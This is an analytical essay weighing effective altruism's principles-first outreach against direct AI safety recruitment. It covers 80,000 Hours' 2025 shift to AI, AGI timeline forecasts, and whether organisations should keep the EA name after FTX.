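By March 2025, Zach was bolder, writing with Oscar that no other set of principles had the same potential to address the world's most pressing problems. But this compares EA's principles only with other principles, so someone could agree and still think that the next dollar should go to an AI safety course.

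He also argues that CEA is especially well placed to promote principles, because it has long done so and already has the staff and programmes. This is a sensible reason for CEA to continue, but not for a new organisation to copy it. For a student organiser, the portfolio argument favours the EA course if the university has a thriving AI safety group and nobody is teaching EA, and the AI safety course if the reverse is true.

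Robinson lists several reasons for moving resources towards particular causes. Some causes may be much more important to work on directly, and an organisation that concentrates on one can build expertise and relationships that a general organisation can't. Scandals also do wider damage in a large, connected community. He sees some merit in criticisms of EA's lack of diversity, conflicts of interest and echo chambers.

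His example of an echo chamber comes from CEA's own circles. Surveys of people at the Meta Coordination Forum can justify a greater focus on existential risk. The organisers then invite more people who work on existential risk, and the next survey supports that focus more strongly. This is a problem for his argument that people from different causes correct one another, since the correction depends on who is invited.

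He also mentions the worry that EA encourages people to maximise. Scope sensitivity implies that more good is better, and none of the four principles defines when someone has done enough. A student who takes this seriously might give up sleep and friends for work, or conclude that a large enough benefit justifies breaking ordinary rules. AI-focused outreach can cause the same problems if organisers tell students that everyone's survival depends on their work, so this concern doesn't clearly favour either approach.

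Robinson responds to these concerns by arguing that people should improve EA rather than abandon it. He doesn't think its principles or community are fatally flawed, and he doesn't know of a comparable community without flaws. He adds that someone who thinks EA has both serious problems and great potential might want to spend more on it. His argument depends on the problems being fixable, which he mostly asserts rather than demonstrates.

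### Are the principles too vague?

One reader of Robinson's post called the principles "applause lights", meaning phrases that win approval without committing anyone to anything. To this reader, recognising tradeoffs sounded like something that would just happen, and scope sensitivity seemed to be part of impartiality. The reader couldn't tell from the list what CEA would do differently.

Robinson answered the complaint about overlap with the cases of the schools programme and the animal sanctuaries, which show that a project can follow one of those two principles without the other. He added that principles are supposed to guide action and don't need to be surprising. The principles also rule some things out, such as funding a sanctuary instead of a company campaign that would help a thousand times as many animals for the same money.

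But the four principles leave the biggest choices open. A malaria researcher and an AI safety researcher can both follow all of them. In a separate discussion, a forum user proposed adding a principle that would help with such choices: different kinds of benefit can be put on a common scale. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy do this when they decide how many doublings of a family's income are as valuable as saving a young child's life. Without such an exchange rate, a person who recognises tradeoffs knows that they must choose but not how. Adding the principle would make the list more useful but also more controversial, since people who agree that numbers matter can disagree widely about the rates.

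Someone else objected that scout mindset isn't enough, because a person can sincerely look for the truth with terrible methods, and that criminal trials often find the truth by having each side argue for a fixed conclusion. A third person replied that trials are designed this way because the public can't trust everyone involved to be impartial, a problem that an individual forming an opinion doesn't face. But a movement does face it, because its leaders may sincerely believe they are impartial while defending their own programmes. A principles-first movement therefore needs outside critics as well as good intentions.

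### Transparency and integrity

The reader who complained about applause lights also wanted transparency on the list. EA grew partly out of GiveWell's charity reviews, which require charities to disclose what they do, and it seemed hypocritical for EA to demand this of charities without doing it too. Robinson had written that he saw the community as CEA's team rather than its customers. The reader answered that team members can't decide how to contribute without knowing the reasons for key decisions.

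Robinson thinks transparency is a means to other goals rather than a goal in itself, and that the right amount varies. GiveWell needs a lot of it, but publishing everything could do harm in biosecurity or private political negotiations. He agreed that CEA should communicate more than it had. The reader objected that scout mindset is no more a goal than transparency is, and that most EA charities have nothing to do with biosecurity. Both objections seem right. Robinson's examples are good reasons for a movement not to promise *complete* transparency, but they don't justify CEA keeping the reasoning behind its ordinary decisions private.

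His explanation for leaving out integrity is better. In a footnote, he calls it extremely important but says many other communities would embrace it too, whereas the four principles are more distinctive of EA. This makes sense if the list is a definition, since a definition of surgery doesn't mention honesty even though we want surgeons to be honest.

CEA also uses the list to decide what to teach and whom to admit to its conferences, and distinctiveness matters much less for those decisions. A person could care about numbers, help distant strangers, weigh tradeoffs carefully and still commit fraud to raise the money. Another forum user thought Robinson had missed one of the lessons of FTX, the importance of integrity and honesty. Robinson could have kept his definition and told organisers to teach integrity as well.

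### Rewards and penalties

The same forum user asked how a strategy could be principles-first without a plan to reward people who uphold the principles or hold people accountable for violating them. The user took the post to mean that CEA was calling its existing programmes principles-first because they weren't devoted to one cause.

This is slightly unfair, since CEA's conference admissions do take the principles into account, but its main measures of success are of other things. Robinson told readers that CEA's recent decisions had put the most emphasis on how many people made positive career changes through its programmes. According to *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA wants at least 10–15% more people at each tier of its funnel in 2026. An organiser who taught students to think for themselves and one who pushed them into approved jobs could do equally well on those measures.

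Besceli would start by asking whether members and organisations actually apply EA principles, how anyone could tell, and what help they need. Besceli concedes that a healthy culture of inquiry is much harder to measure than engagement. The head of CEA's growth work replied that a question nobody acts on doesn't help anyone, and that CEA needs measures to see whether people are acting, even though every measure has downsides. Zach and Oscar had already said that growth could damage the community's culture and reasoning, and that they were trying to minimise this risk.

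Parikh and Zhang suggested two more direct measures. The first is how many people explicitly use EA principles in large life decisions. The second is how many can explain the main disagreements between people who prioritise the long-term future and people who prioritise the near term, and between those who help humans and those who help animals. A student organiser could test the second before and after a course. The organiser would score well if students understood the case for a cause they had rejected.

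It would be hard for CEA to penalize people for lacking a scout mindset, because somebody would have to judge how they think, and members might learn to agree with the judge. It is easier to tell when someone has lied, hidden a conflict of interest or misused a grant. CEA could therefore enforce standards against these most easily, but Robinson did not include them in his list.

### What if there is little time?

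All of this takes time, and some people think there is little left before AGI. A long-time member who replied to Besceli said that shorter timelines leave less room for debate and make action more urgent, even under great uncertainty. This makes EA feel less like an open question. The member thought it was reasonable to be sad about that but right to accept it, because EA has always been about doing good as well as thinking about it.

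In the model above, shorter AI timelines lower *p* because they leave fewer years for a more important problem to appear and for people to act on it. If *p* falls from 30% to 10%, adaptability is worth 0.1 instead of 0.3. Faster AI progress might also raise *p* by creating new problems sooner, such as the treatment of digital minds. But these problems would strengthen the principles-first case only if people could switch to them quickly, and established members seem reluctant to switch at all.

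AI-focused outreach is slow too. *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* lists what has to happen before a programme reaches its full potential. Organisers have to plan, run, improve and expand it. Several groups of students have to go through it, advance in their careers until they can do useful research, and then do the research. An EA course involves all these steps, and its students also need time to decide to work on AI, which in Robinson's case was considerable. Short timelines therefore count against both courses, and somewhat more against the EA course.

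Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* disputes the assumption that people should plan mainly for AGI coming soon. In one of its scenarios, AI fully automates AI research only by the end of 2045. That would give the AI safety community about 20 more years to improve its strategy and build up resources, though it might struggle to spend them well. Today's students would have whole careers to change direction, and a course that taught them how to choose would have plenty of time to prove useful. The weight of this argument depends on how likely such a late date is. An organiser who expects AGI within three years should probably look for people who could start useful work now, rather than run either course for first-year students.

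## What is the case for recruiting directly into AI safety?

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. It thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, and that people could still influence the laws and norms around it. It had ranked AI risk as the top problem since 2016, but much of its output hadn't reflected this. For example, only about 12 of the 38 podcast episodes it released in 2024 focused on AI.

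The podcast team now expected about 80% of its episodes over the next two years to be about AI. The website would publish no new articles on unrelated topics for the foreseeable future. The job board would still list jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate, but staff would spend less time looking for them. Advisers had already favoured people interested in AI, so their work changed less. Staff would choose projects by how much they helped AI go better, rather than how closely they were related to AI, so work on engineered pandemics could still qualify.

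80,000 Hours kept its old articles and career guide online. It still called itself cause-neutral, meaning it would change its focus if it concluded that another problem was more pressing. It also said that not everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI. CEA's chief of staff replied that 80,000 Hours was putting EA principles into practice, though CEA might disagree on some details.

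The new focus soon affected what the organisation produced. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported new articles on AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse of AI, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of society to AI systems. It also started a YouTube channel, AI in Context, whose first long video had 5.1 million views by September 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, the organisation had grown to 50 staff by about the start of 2026. It was preparing a new edition of its career guide with two extra chapters on AI.

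People who favour recruiting directly into AI safety make four claims: AI is the most pressing problem, time is short, many suitable people will never care about EA, and recruiters should be open about what they want. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

### AI as the most pressing problem

In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) ranks the dangers of advanced AI above all other problems "by a considerable margin". It expects that by 2040, and possibly much sooner, AI will probably be able to do the most economically valuable mental work. Such systems could help a small group stage a coup, or could pursue goals of their own, and humanity might go extinct or lose control of its future. Only a few thousand people work on these dangers, compared with millions on conventional social issues, and institutions for governing AI are still taking shape.

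One forum reader was disappointed by the announcement despite working on AI full-time. They thought that AI risk outranks every other cause only if we give great weight to future generations, and perhaps only on "fanatical" views, which let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh almost anything else. Other readers replied that people don't need philosophy to want to stop something that could kill their children. Like Nanda's pitch, this reply shows that AI risk is very important, but not that it is more important than factory farming.

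Another reply did attempt a comparison, suggesting that campaigning for a pause in AI development might cost a few billion dollars for each extra year gained, or around $1 per year of healthy life. The arithmetic is roughly right, since about eight billion people would each gain a year, but it assumes that the campaign would succeed and that everyone would otherwise die. If each assumption had only a one in ten chance of being true, the cost would be about $100 per year of healthy life. Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, thought the risks were high enough to put AI first without fanaticism, though this might require some concern for future people.

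Even if AI safety is the most important cause, an organiser still has to work out which message leads to more good work, and that depends partly on how *much* more important AI safety is. Say a general message reaches 1,000 people, of whom 20 go into AI safety and 40 into other causes. An AI message reaches only 500, but 30 of them go into AI safety. If someone in another cause does *v* times as much good as someone in AI safety, the general message is worth 20 + 40*v* and the AI message is worth 30, so the AI message does more good when *v* is below a quarter. These numbers are invented, but Koehler reasoned similarly, writing that the shift might well shrink the audience but could still be worth it because careers differ so much in impact.

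Some critics thought 80,000 Hours wasn't alarmed enough. One argued that it had spent years encouraging smart young people to improve AI companies from the inside, and that the companies had hired them and kept racing. This critic saw no safe way to build AGI any time soon and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign to stop it. Koehler replied that working out how to enforce a pause would fit the new focus, but she was less pessimistic about AGI and doubted that the whole world would give up such a lucrative technology. So even people who agree that AI is the top problem can disagree about whether a particular AI job helps. This matters for recruitment because 80,000 Hours itself lists working at an AI company among the roles where a person could accidentally do a lot of harm.

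### How much time is left?

The 2025 announcement justified its timing partly with an AGI forecast from Metaculus, a prediction website. A reader objected that an AI could meet the forecast's definition of AGI by passing a few tests, including assembling a complicated model car, without being able to replace most office workers. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy and said the post included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved.

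80,000 Hours later became a little more cautious, replacing "AGI by 2030" with "AGI within the next decade" in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) after January 2026, according to a footnote on the page. It still considered AGI by 2030 plausible, but thought arrival between 2030 and 2035 was more likely, and gave neither period a probability above one half.

Other forecasts then moved the opposite way. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75% (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). That spring, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028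 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, the group's timelines shortened only slightly (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts substantially on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence was an estimate by the AI evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. In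 August, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of so large an AI-driven speed-up by November was below 4%.

If anything, these forecasts make the 2025 premise look too cautious. But Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted any would undermine their main conclusions. A forecast that moves by about a year in three months could also move back, so recruiters should plan for a range of dates.

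Having less time before AGI doesn't always favour the AI safety course. The table uses invented preparation times for three recruits to show how many years of useful work each could do before AGI.

| Recruit | AGI in 2 years | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced professional, ready in 6 months | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Student from an AI safety course, ready in 3 years | 0 | 2 | 7 |
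| Student from an EA course, ready in 4 years | 0 | 1 | 6 |

If AGI is ten years away, the student from the AI safety course has only a small advantage over the one from the EA course. If it is five years away, the advantage is twofold, and if it is two years away, neither student is ready in time. Urgency therefore favours the AI safety course most when AGI is near but still far enough away for students to get ready.

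80,000 Hours has moved some way towards recruiting people who already have the skills. In 2023 it restarted its headhunting service, partly because its staff thought transformative AI had become more likely to arrive soon. The service gives employers lists of promising candidates. 80,000 Hours has since begun offering advice to talented people who could soon contribute to AI safety, instead of waiting for them to apply.

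The table assumes that work stops mattering when AGI arrives, but governments may need knowledgeable people most in the months afterwards. It also treats all AI safety jobs alike, but a superhuman AI researcher would probably reduce the need for junior human researchers before it reduced the need for people who negotiate treaties. Lifland and colleagues conclude from their forecast that companies should urgently pause or slow development, ideally followed by an international agreement. Anyone who agrees should probably recruit officials, lawyers and campaigners as well as machine learning students.

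### People who will never care about EA

Many people worry about AI but have no interest in comparing it with malaria or factory farming. A civil servant who already thinks AI is dangerous might drop out of an EA course before it gets to AI. 80,000 Hours hoped its new message would appeal to older people and to those who respond to urgency. Older recruits are especially useful if time is short, because they can often contribute sooner.

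80,000 Hours' videos have reached far more people than are ever likely to join EA. But it has reason to be wary of large audiences. It spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, then cut back because the ads and sponsorships weren't attracting promising users cheaply enough.

An AI message also loses people. The full-time AI worker pointed out that existential risk isn't the top cause for most people in EA, and cited an EA Survey finding that about 30% of people in EA say they wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause. The finding is a good warning about these losses, but the survey can't measure how many people an AI message would attract, because it leaves out people whom EA's current message never attracted.

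A co-founder of Mieux Donner, a French organisation that raises money for effective charities, described one such possible loss. He had found 80,000 Hours while looking for ways to do good through his career, and was quite sure he would have skipped a site about AI careers. He eventually came to consider existential risk a top priority. In the year before the announcement, the largest share of his donations went to AI, and he managed the translation of the career guide into French. His story resembles Robinson's, except that he came in through a website anyone could find.

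Another question is what the new recruits will do. Matt Reardon, who worked at 80,000 Hours for three years according to *12 theses on ea*, raised it in his 2025 post *The soul of EA is in trouble*. BlueDot runs introductory courses on AI, and Reardon complained that its most digestible reading on the risks covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before anything that might threaten humanity's future. He had more than once met impressive people who had finished the course but seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk. A few conversations don't show how common this is, but they do show how a course could attract talented people and still miss its purpose.

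Koehler shared this concern. The internal strategy for the 80,000 Hours website is to change how aware readers are of what AI could do, how much they use ideas such as impartiality and scope sensitivity, and what job they have. Koehler expected to lose some readers by attempting all three, but thought it was worth it because people might otherwise jump into any job with "AI safety" in its name. Under the May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours still seeks people who are open to thinking altruistically and impartially, and decides case by case whether to help those with other motives.

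A recruit's views on EA probably don't matter much if the employer already knows what needs doing and can check the work. They matter more when the recruit has to choose a research agenda, start an organisation or decide whether to stay at an AI company. A good AI safety course could teach people to think about those choices without teaching the rest of EA.

### Being open about the aim

Organisers of the EA group at the University of Chicago used to ask students finishing their introductory course to sign up for advice from 80,000 Hours. Shortly before the announcement, they had begun to feel uncomfortable about this, because they had presented the service as good for all kinds of EA careers while knowing it leaned heavily towards AI. One of them now expected the group to stop recommending it.

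Another forum user said that sending students to 80,000 Hours would feel like "a bit of a bait and switch", since the advice could only lead one way. A third thought the change was a substantial improvement, because students should know before they ask for advice if an adviser has strong views about where it should lead. The third user was right, because a bait and switch depends on hiding where the advice leads, and 80,000 Hours had just announced that. Koehler suggested that organisers offer several sources of career advice and tell students what they thought 80,000 Hours might be overlooking.

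The honesty argument is strongest against outreach that understates how much existential risk motivates it, which is what most of the 2023 working group worried about. But honesty only requires recruiters to state the aims they actually have. Reardon thought that defending the AI focus as more honest begged the question, since it assumed that organisers had wanted AI safety workers all along. Some organisers wanted students to do whatever was best, all things considered, and an organiser who would be delighted to see a student choose to work on malaria isn't hiding anything by running an EA course.

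Candour can also conflict with reaching a wider audience. According to Reardon, some of the more successful AI organisations avoid talking about AI killing everyone, in case this puts off talented people. If recruiters advertise a course on copyright and discrimination when their real worry is extinction, they are no more open than someone who advertises an EA course in the hope of producing AI researchers.

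### Has the cause replaced the question?

Reardon's larger worry was that people who take up AI safety in order to do good will lose sight of that goal. An organisation might soften its message to gain talent and influence that it intends to use later to prevent a catastrophe. By then its new staff may not share the original aim, or its leaders may have grown used to putting off the unpopular part. Reardon compared this to an idealistic politician who makes one compromise after another. The post opens with a retreat at which a renamed EA group showed little interest in giving or animals, but Reardon labels the story as fictionalised, so it illustrates the worry but isn't evidence for it. Reardon didn't think things had reached a crisis and considered most current compromises reasonable.

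In the post, Reardon called 80,000 Hours the clearest example of the trend. Reardon argued that the organization's main job had been to compare problems, and that it was now effectively saying the analysis was done.

Koehler agreed with several of Reardon's worries but rejected this description, arguing that no organisation can pursue "the good" directly, so each has to aim at some stand-in for it. 80,000 Hours had previously aimed at career changes and now aimed at helping people make AGI go well. As evidence that the thinking had continued, Koehler said that Bowerman's top proactive priority for several recent weeks had been working out which dangers within AI most needed more people. Staff also argued about how to compare human coups carried out with AI, the treatment of digital minds, and AI systems with catastrophic goals of their own.

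Reardon wasn't fully persuaded. Reardon thought the central issue was whether to emphasize the process of working out how to do good or the conclusion that AI should go well. Koehler was trying to do both, and Reardon doubted that even Koehler could manage it.

Koehler's examples are a good answer to the charge that 80,000 Hours had stopped thinking about what does the most good. They don't address the worry about other causes, because every problem on Bowerman's list involved AI. If something unrelated to AI became more pressing, 80,000 Hours would probably have to learn this from someone else, since it now does little research outside AI. Its promise to remain cause-neutral therefore depends on other organisations continuing to compare causes, and Koehler wanted to see more of that research.

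### A missing way in

In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved in EA, more than any other answer. Bowerman told critics that the organisation's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into EA. One critic replied that it played an enormous role in bringing people in, whatever its purpose. Koehler guessed that this contribution would fall at least slightly. Chana Messinger, who runs the organisation's video programme, thought the shift was worthwhile but called it "definitely a hit" to the top of the funnel.

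Several readers wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its general service and launch the AI work under another name. One argued that some organisation should give career advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours should do it because it is well placed to. Another reader pointed out that the same argument works for AI, since there should be an excellent source of AI career advice and 80,000 Hours could provide it sooner than anyone else.

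Both arguments are reasonable, so the choice depends on which gap someone else could fill faster. 80,000 Hours already had knowledgeable staff and a website with 6.6 million visits in 2024, while a new AI site would have needed time to build an audience. Probably Good gives general career advice and Animal Advocacy Careers covers animal work, but one critic called these alternatives "minnows" compared with 80,000 Hours. A more sympathetic reader noted that several organisations can give career advice, whereas the movement can't easily support two EA Forums. Others can therefore replace what was lost, though a new organisation will take years to become as well known as one that had operated for more than a decade.

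### Could it change back?

Some readers worried that 80,000 Hours would lose the trust it had earned as a broad adviser if AI levelled off at impressive but ordinary abilities. Koehler accepted the risk, adding that slow progress would be worse for the organisation but better for the world. A forum user asked why nobody counted the credit 80,000 Hours would earn for being right. As of late 2026, a plateau looks much less likely than it did when readers raised the objection. Even so, an organisation will keep its credibility more easily if it says AGI is *plausible* by a certain date than if it tells students to expect it by then.

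One reader asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to returning to a broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated test by 2030. The organization had already said it would look for signs that the strategy was going wrong, but it set a fairly high threshold for changing course. The May 2026 strategy says only that it would change if AI were no longer the most pressing problem.

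80,000 Hours could publish a few warning signs and promise to review its strategy, though not necessarily reverse it, if they appeared. A numerical trigger would be crude, because an AI system can pass a test without being transformative, and investment can fall for reasons that have little to do with danger. Outsiders currently have little way of telling what would prompt a review. When the organisation lengthened its AGI timeline in early 2026, it kept the strategy. That was sensible, since AGI in the early 2030s would still be soon, but it shows that a modest change in dates isn't enough to change the strategy.

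Other complaints were about how 80,000 Hours made the announcement. A reader who works on global health found its upbeat tone hurtful and thought the downsides for people in other causes were barely mentioned in it. Bowerman apologised, and Koehler, who had reviewed the draft, wished it had included more of the thinking behind the tradeoffs.

A student about to start university objected that 80,000 Hours had given no public warning and held no public consultation before its announcement. Its career coaching had helped the student move from clinical medicine towards biosecurity, and the student didn't know who would now do the same for others. Someone replied that 80,000 Hours was independent and should do what it thought best, and that a few months' notice would have achieved little. Another said the announcement only made official what had long been true, and that young people could make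 better decisions now that it was public. The student partly came round to this view.

80,000 Hours probably didn't owe the movement a vote on the shift, but advance notice is a more modest request, and it deserved more weight than it got in the reply. Messinger mentioned that staff had been discussing the shift for more than a year, which suggests that they didn't rush the decision but also had time to warn people. Probably Good could have spent a few months preparing for more applicants, and university organisers could have rewritten their courses before the next students arrived.

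## Did the scandals count for or against the EA name?

80,000 Hours could shift its focus without changing its name, which had never included the words "effective altruism". Other people and organisations had to decide how openly to associate with EA. Some concluded from FTX's collapse that anyone with useful work to do should avoid the label. Others thought too many people had already dropped it, which was making the damage worse.

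### Why keep a distance?

A damaged name can put people off. A student who knows EA only from Bankman-Fried's trial may ignore an email about an introductory course, and an official may not want colleagues to know that a policy idea came from an EA group. Zach Robinson reported that the perceived damage to the brand made some people nervous about taking communications jobs at CEA. One candidate had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put EA on her CV. These are anecdotes from a single employer, but they involve people who were interested enough to consider working at CEA, which would not hear from anyone the name had put off sooner.

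People who wanted distance also worried about reputational contagion, where a scandal damages other people or projects because outsiders see them as connected. A simple model shows when dropping a shared name would help. Suppose *n* organisations share the name, and each independently has a probability *q* of causing a serious scandal in a given year. Let *c* be the probability that outsiders connect a given organisation with another's scandal. An organisation's chance of suffering from at least one scandal that year, including its own, is then 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *cq*)ⁿ⁻¹.

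If 50 organisations each have a 1% chance of a scandal in a given year, and outsiders always connect them with one another, each has about a 40% chance of suffering some damage that year. An organisation that drops the name and cuts *c*, the chance that outsiders connect it with another organisation's scandal, to 10% lowers its risk to about 6%. If *c* falls only to 80%, the risk is still about 33%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the benefit of dropping the name depends on how much of the connection comes from the name. The model also ignores the benefits of a shared name, such as the credit a new AI safety group might get from EA's record on malaria.

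Events at OpenAI suggested that much of the connection between EA and AI companies comes from individual people. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and within five days he had his job back. Two of the directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA organisations, and critics accused the movement of nearly wrecking a leading AI company. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI later concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal, but by then the accusation had circulated for months. OpenAI had never used the EA name, so the critics must have made the connection through the directors' careers. AI safety researchers who wanted to work with companies or governments now had another reason to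 leave EA off their CVs.

In a smaller case in 2026, Manifund, an EA fundraising body, hired Caroline Ellison, a convicted fraudster who once ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, for its administrative staff. The decision caused considerable uproar, and Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) used a photograph of Ellison to illustrate an attack on how the whole movement spends its money. One organisation's hiring decision became part of a story about everyone, which is the kind of contagion people feared. But Manifund doesn't have "EA" in its name either. An organisation that wants distance from the movement would probably need different staff, donors and board members, which is much harder than choosing a new name.

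### Why stay?

Zach and Oscar argued in 2025 that EA had done too little to defend itself and so had "let critics define us". If people in EA stop talking about it, an outsider who looks it up will mostly find what its critics have written. People who drop the EA name can also make others more likely to drop it. Respected researchers and officials may do so first, because they have the most to lose from being associated with a name that has a bad reputation. The people who still use the name then look less respectable on average, which gives them more reason to drop it too.

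Robinson describes this as a collective action problem, in which people benefit from the brand without contributing to it. Suppose that ten respected researchers owe their careers partly to EA. Each one who says so loses two points of reputation but raises the standing of all ten, including their own, by half a point. If all ten speak up, each ends up three points better off. But whatever the others do, each would do 1.5 points better by keeping quiet, so without some encouragement nobody speaks up.

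The argument works only if openness improves the name. If it doesn't, everyone is better off keeping quiet, and people who felt the kind of civic duty to associate with EA that MacAskill has suggested they should feel would be making a sacrifice for nothing.

CEA has some evidence that encouragement changes behaviour. One of its staff wrote an April Fools' post mocking people who call themselves "EA-adjacent". The candidate who had worried about her CV read it, felt embarrassed and applied for a job. Robinson thinks members have generally become more willing to associate with EA in public. This shows that some people had kept quiet out of embarrassment, but not that speaking up changed outsiders' views.

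Harri Besceli thinks embarrassment explains only part of the reluctance to use the EA label. In Besceli's experience, many people who have been involved for years no longer feel that the community reflects their values. Encouragement won't bring them back, because bad press isn't why they dropped the label.

People who hide a connection to EA also risk being found out. Old forum posts, grant records and conference programmes are easy to find, and an opponent can use them to accuse the person of having something to hide, which may do more harm than the connection itself would have done. But a student organiser who advertises an AI safety course without mentioning EA isn't hiding a connection, because the course is about AI safety. If an EA funder is paying for the course and a student asks, the organiser should say so.

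### What do people think of EA?

Surveys suggest that most people who have heard of EA don't dislike it, which weakens the case for distance. Zach reports that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in EA, studied opinion between February and April 2025 and found that sentiment among people familiar with EA was largely positive and similar to the year before. Zach and Oscar had concluded from earlier research that few people know or understand EA, so most opinions about it are probably still easy to change.

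Peter Singer, a philosopher whose work helped inspire the movement, cites more recent evidence from *The Economist* in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). He says most people who know what EA stands for support it, and contrasts this with President Trump's net approval rating of −26. The comparison is unfair to Trump because almost every American has an opinion about the president, while people who can describe EA's tenets have often sought them out.

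The same problem limits what we can learn from the 2025 survey. People who hear about a charity movement and find it unappealing may forget it, so they don't count as familiar. Average opinion among people familiar with EA could also fall without anyone changing their mind. If politicians attack EA on television, many people will first hear of it from someone who hates it, and they will join the "familiar" group with a low opinion.

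An AI safety organisation depends less on average opinion than on the goodwill of particular people, such as the computer science students it hopes to recruit, the officials it advises and its donors. A national survey would include very few of them. The 2023 working group had important audiences in mind when it rated the brand damage as roughly moderate, and its rating is compatible with a mostly indifferent public and a few hostile offices in Washington. The surveys do count against the claim that FTX made EA toxic to everyone who has heard of it, but they can't show whether a congressional aide would take a meeting.

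### CEA's attempt to repair the brand

CEA chose to keep the name and improve what people associate with it. Under the strategy for 2025 and 2026, Zach and Oscar wanted CEA to speak more to outsiders, after a year spent mostly addressing the EA community. They regarded the brand and dependence on few funders as two of the movement's biggest bottlenecks. Success would mean that more people recognised and understood EA, the public and the press viewed it more favourably, and members were more willing to associate with it. They also wanted people in EA to be able to work in other settings without having to hide or disguise their ideas and connections.

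Progress was slow. CEA began 2025 with one full-time communications employee and hoped to have seven by December. It hired five more but lost three, so it ended the year with three. The team relaunched the movement's main website, started a campaign of personal stories from members, and gained 15% more followers on social media. It also tried supporting people who could speak publicly for EA, but limited this work because coordinating with them took too much time.

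Zach admitted that none of this had yet produced significant results outside the EA community. He thought the brand had at least stabilised, but suggested that time since FTX might have helped more than CEA's work. The admission makes the rest of the report easier to believe. It also means nobody knows whether CEA's plan works, because three people in one year are a poor test of whether a movement can repair its reputation.

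CEA's programmes grew in the same year, so the name evidently didn't stop people from joining. It may still have put many others off, since an organisation that advertises more can grow even if a smaller share of the people it reaches respond. To find out, CEA could advertise the same course with and without "effective altruism" in the title, send each version to a random half of a university's students, and compare who applies and who is still attending at the end. This would be cheaper than a national survey and a much better test.

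EA then got more attention than CEA could have arranged. In the AFP interview that eNCA carried, Robinson called the scrutiny since the summer a chance to open up instead of retreating, because people had become curious about EA. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, though this meant "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

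### A problem of brand or of trust?

In May 2026 Besceli argued that CEA was trying to fix the wrong problem. CEA holds that FTX and hostile coverage damaged the EA brand, and that better communication can help repair it. Besceli replied that FTX also happened *within* EA. Many EA leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried, and members who trusted those leaders' judgement had some reason to trust it less afterwards. Better publicity can correct misunderstandings, but people who understood what went wrong need evidence that the movement has become more trustworthy.

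A loss of trust does more damage in EA than it would in a movement whose members agreed about one cause, because EA members rely heavily on one another's judgement. Nobody can personally check the evidence on malaria nets, hen cages and AI alignment, so a donor or student has to believe what specialists in each area say. Besceli accepts that this is necessary.

Besceli wants more attention to governance, transparency, accountability and the quality of people's reasoning. In FTX's case, this might have meant limiting how much of an organisation's budget could come from one donor, publishing leaders' roles in donors' projects, and giving someone the job of following up warnings about major donors. These measures might not have exposed the fraud, which FTX's own investors and lenders also missed. But they could have made EA less dependent on Bankman-Fried and made its leaders slower to present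 him as an example.

CEA's strategy lists scandals and bad actors among the risks of growth, and CEA has been trying to find more funders and to separate from Effective Ventures. Besceli also praises the lessons that CEA's leaders published about Effective Ventures. But the complaint is about priorities, and it fits CEA's brand goals for 2025, which covered public opinion, spokespeople, media and communications staff, but not how leaders should handle conflicts of interest or warnings about donors.

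Besceli also objects to CEA's aim of "honest and positive messaging", because some relevant facts about EA aren't positive. For example, most of the 2023 working group thought that much EA outreach understated its motive of reducing existential risk. A communications team trying to be positive would have little reason to mention this, but a student choosing between courses would want to know. CEA could answer the objection by promising to publish unflattering information that would affect someone's decision to join or donate.

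One reader who welcomed Besceli's post still found it hard to trust any paid community builder, whether a priest, an orchestra conductor or an EA organiser, because they all have conflicts of interest. The reader also thought it made sense to grow the movement and measure how well its organisers were doing, but couldn't reconcile this with their distrust. Better governance can reduce that tension but won't remove it, since somebody has to pay the organisers.

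If Besceli is right, a new name wouldn't solve the problem. An AI safety group with the same donors, board and habit of deferring to a few prominent people would have EA's weaknesses, but without the EA name people would be less likely to expect them. Having several funders and an independent board would fix some of those weaknesses under any name.

### From experiment to lifeboat

Matt Reardon gave another account of the retreat in a 2026 post, arguing that FTX sped up two trends that had already begun. EA was becoming more professional, with proper offices, salaries and human resources policies, and its members increasingly agreed that AI was the most important problem.

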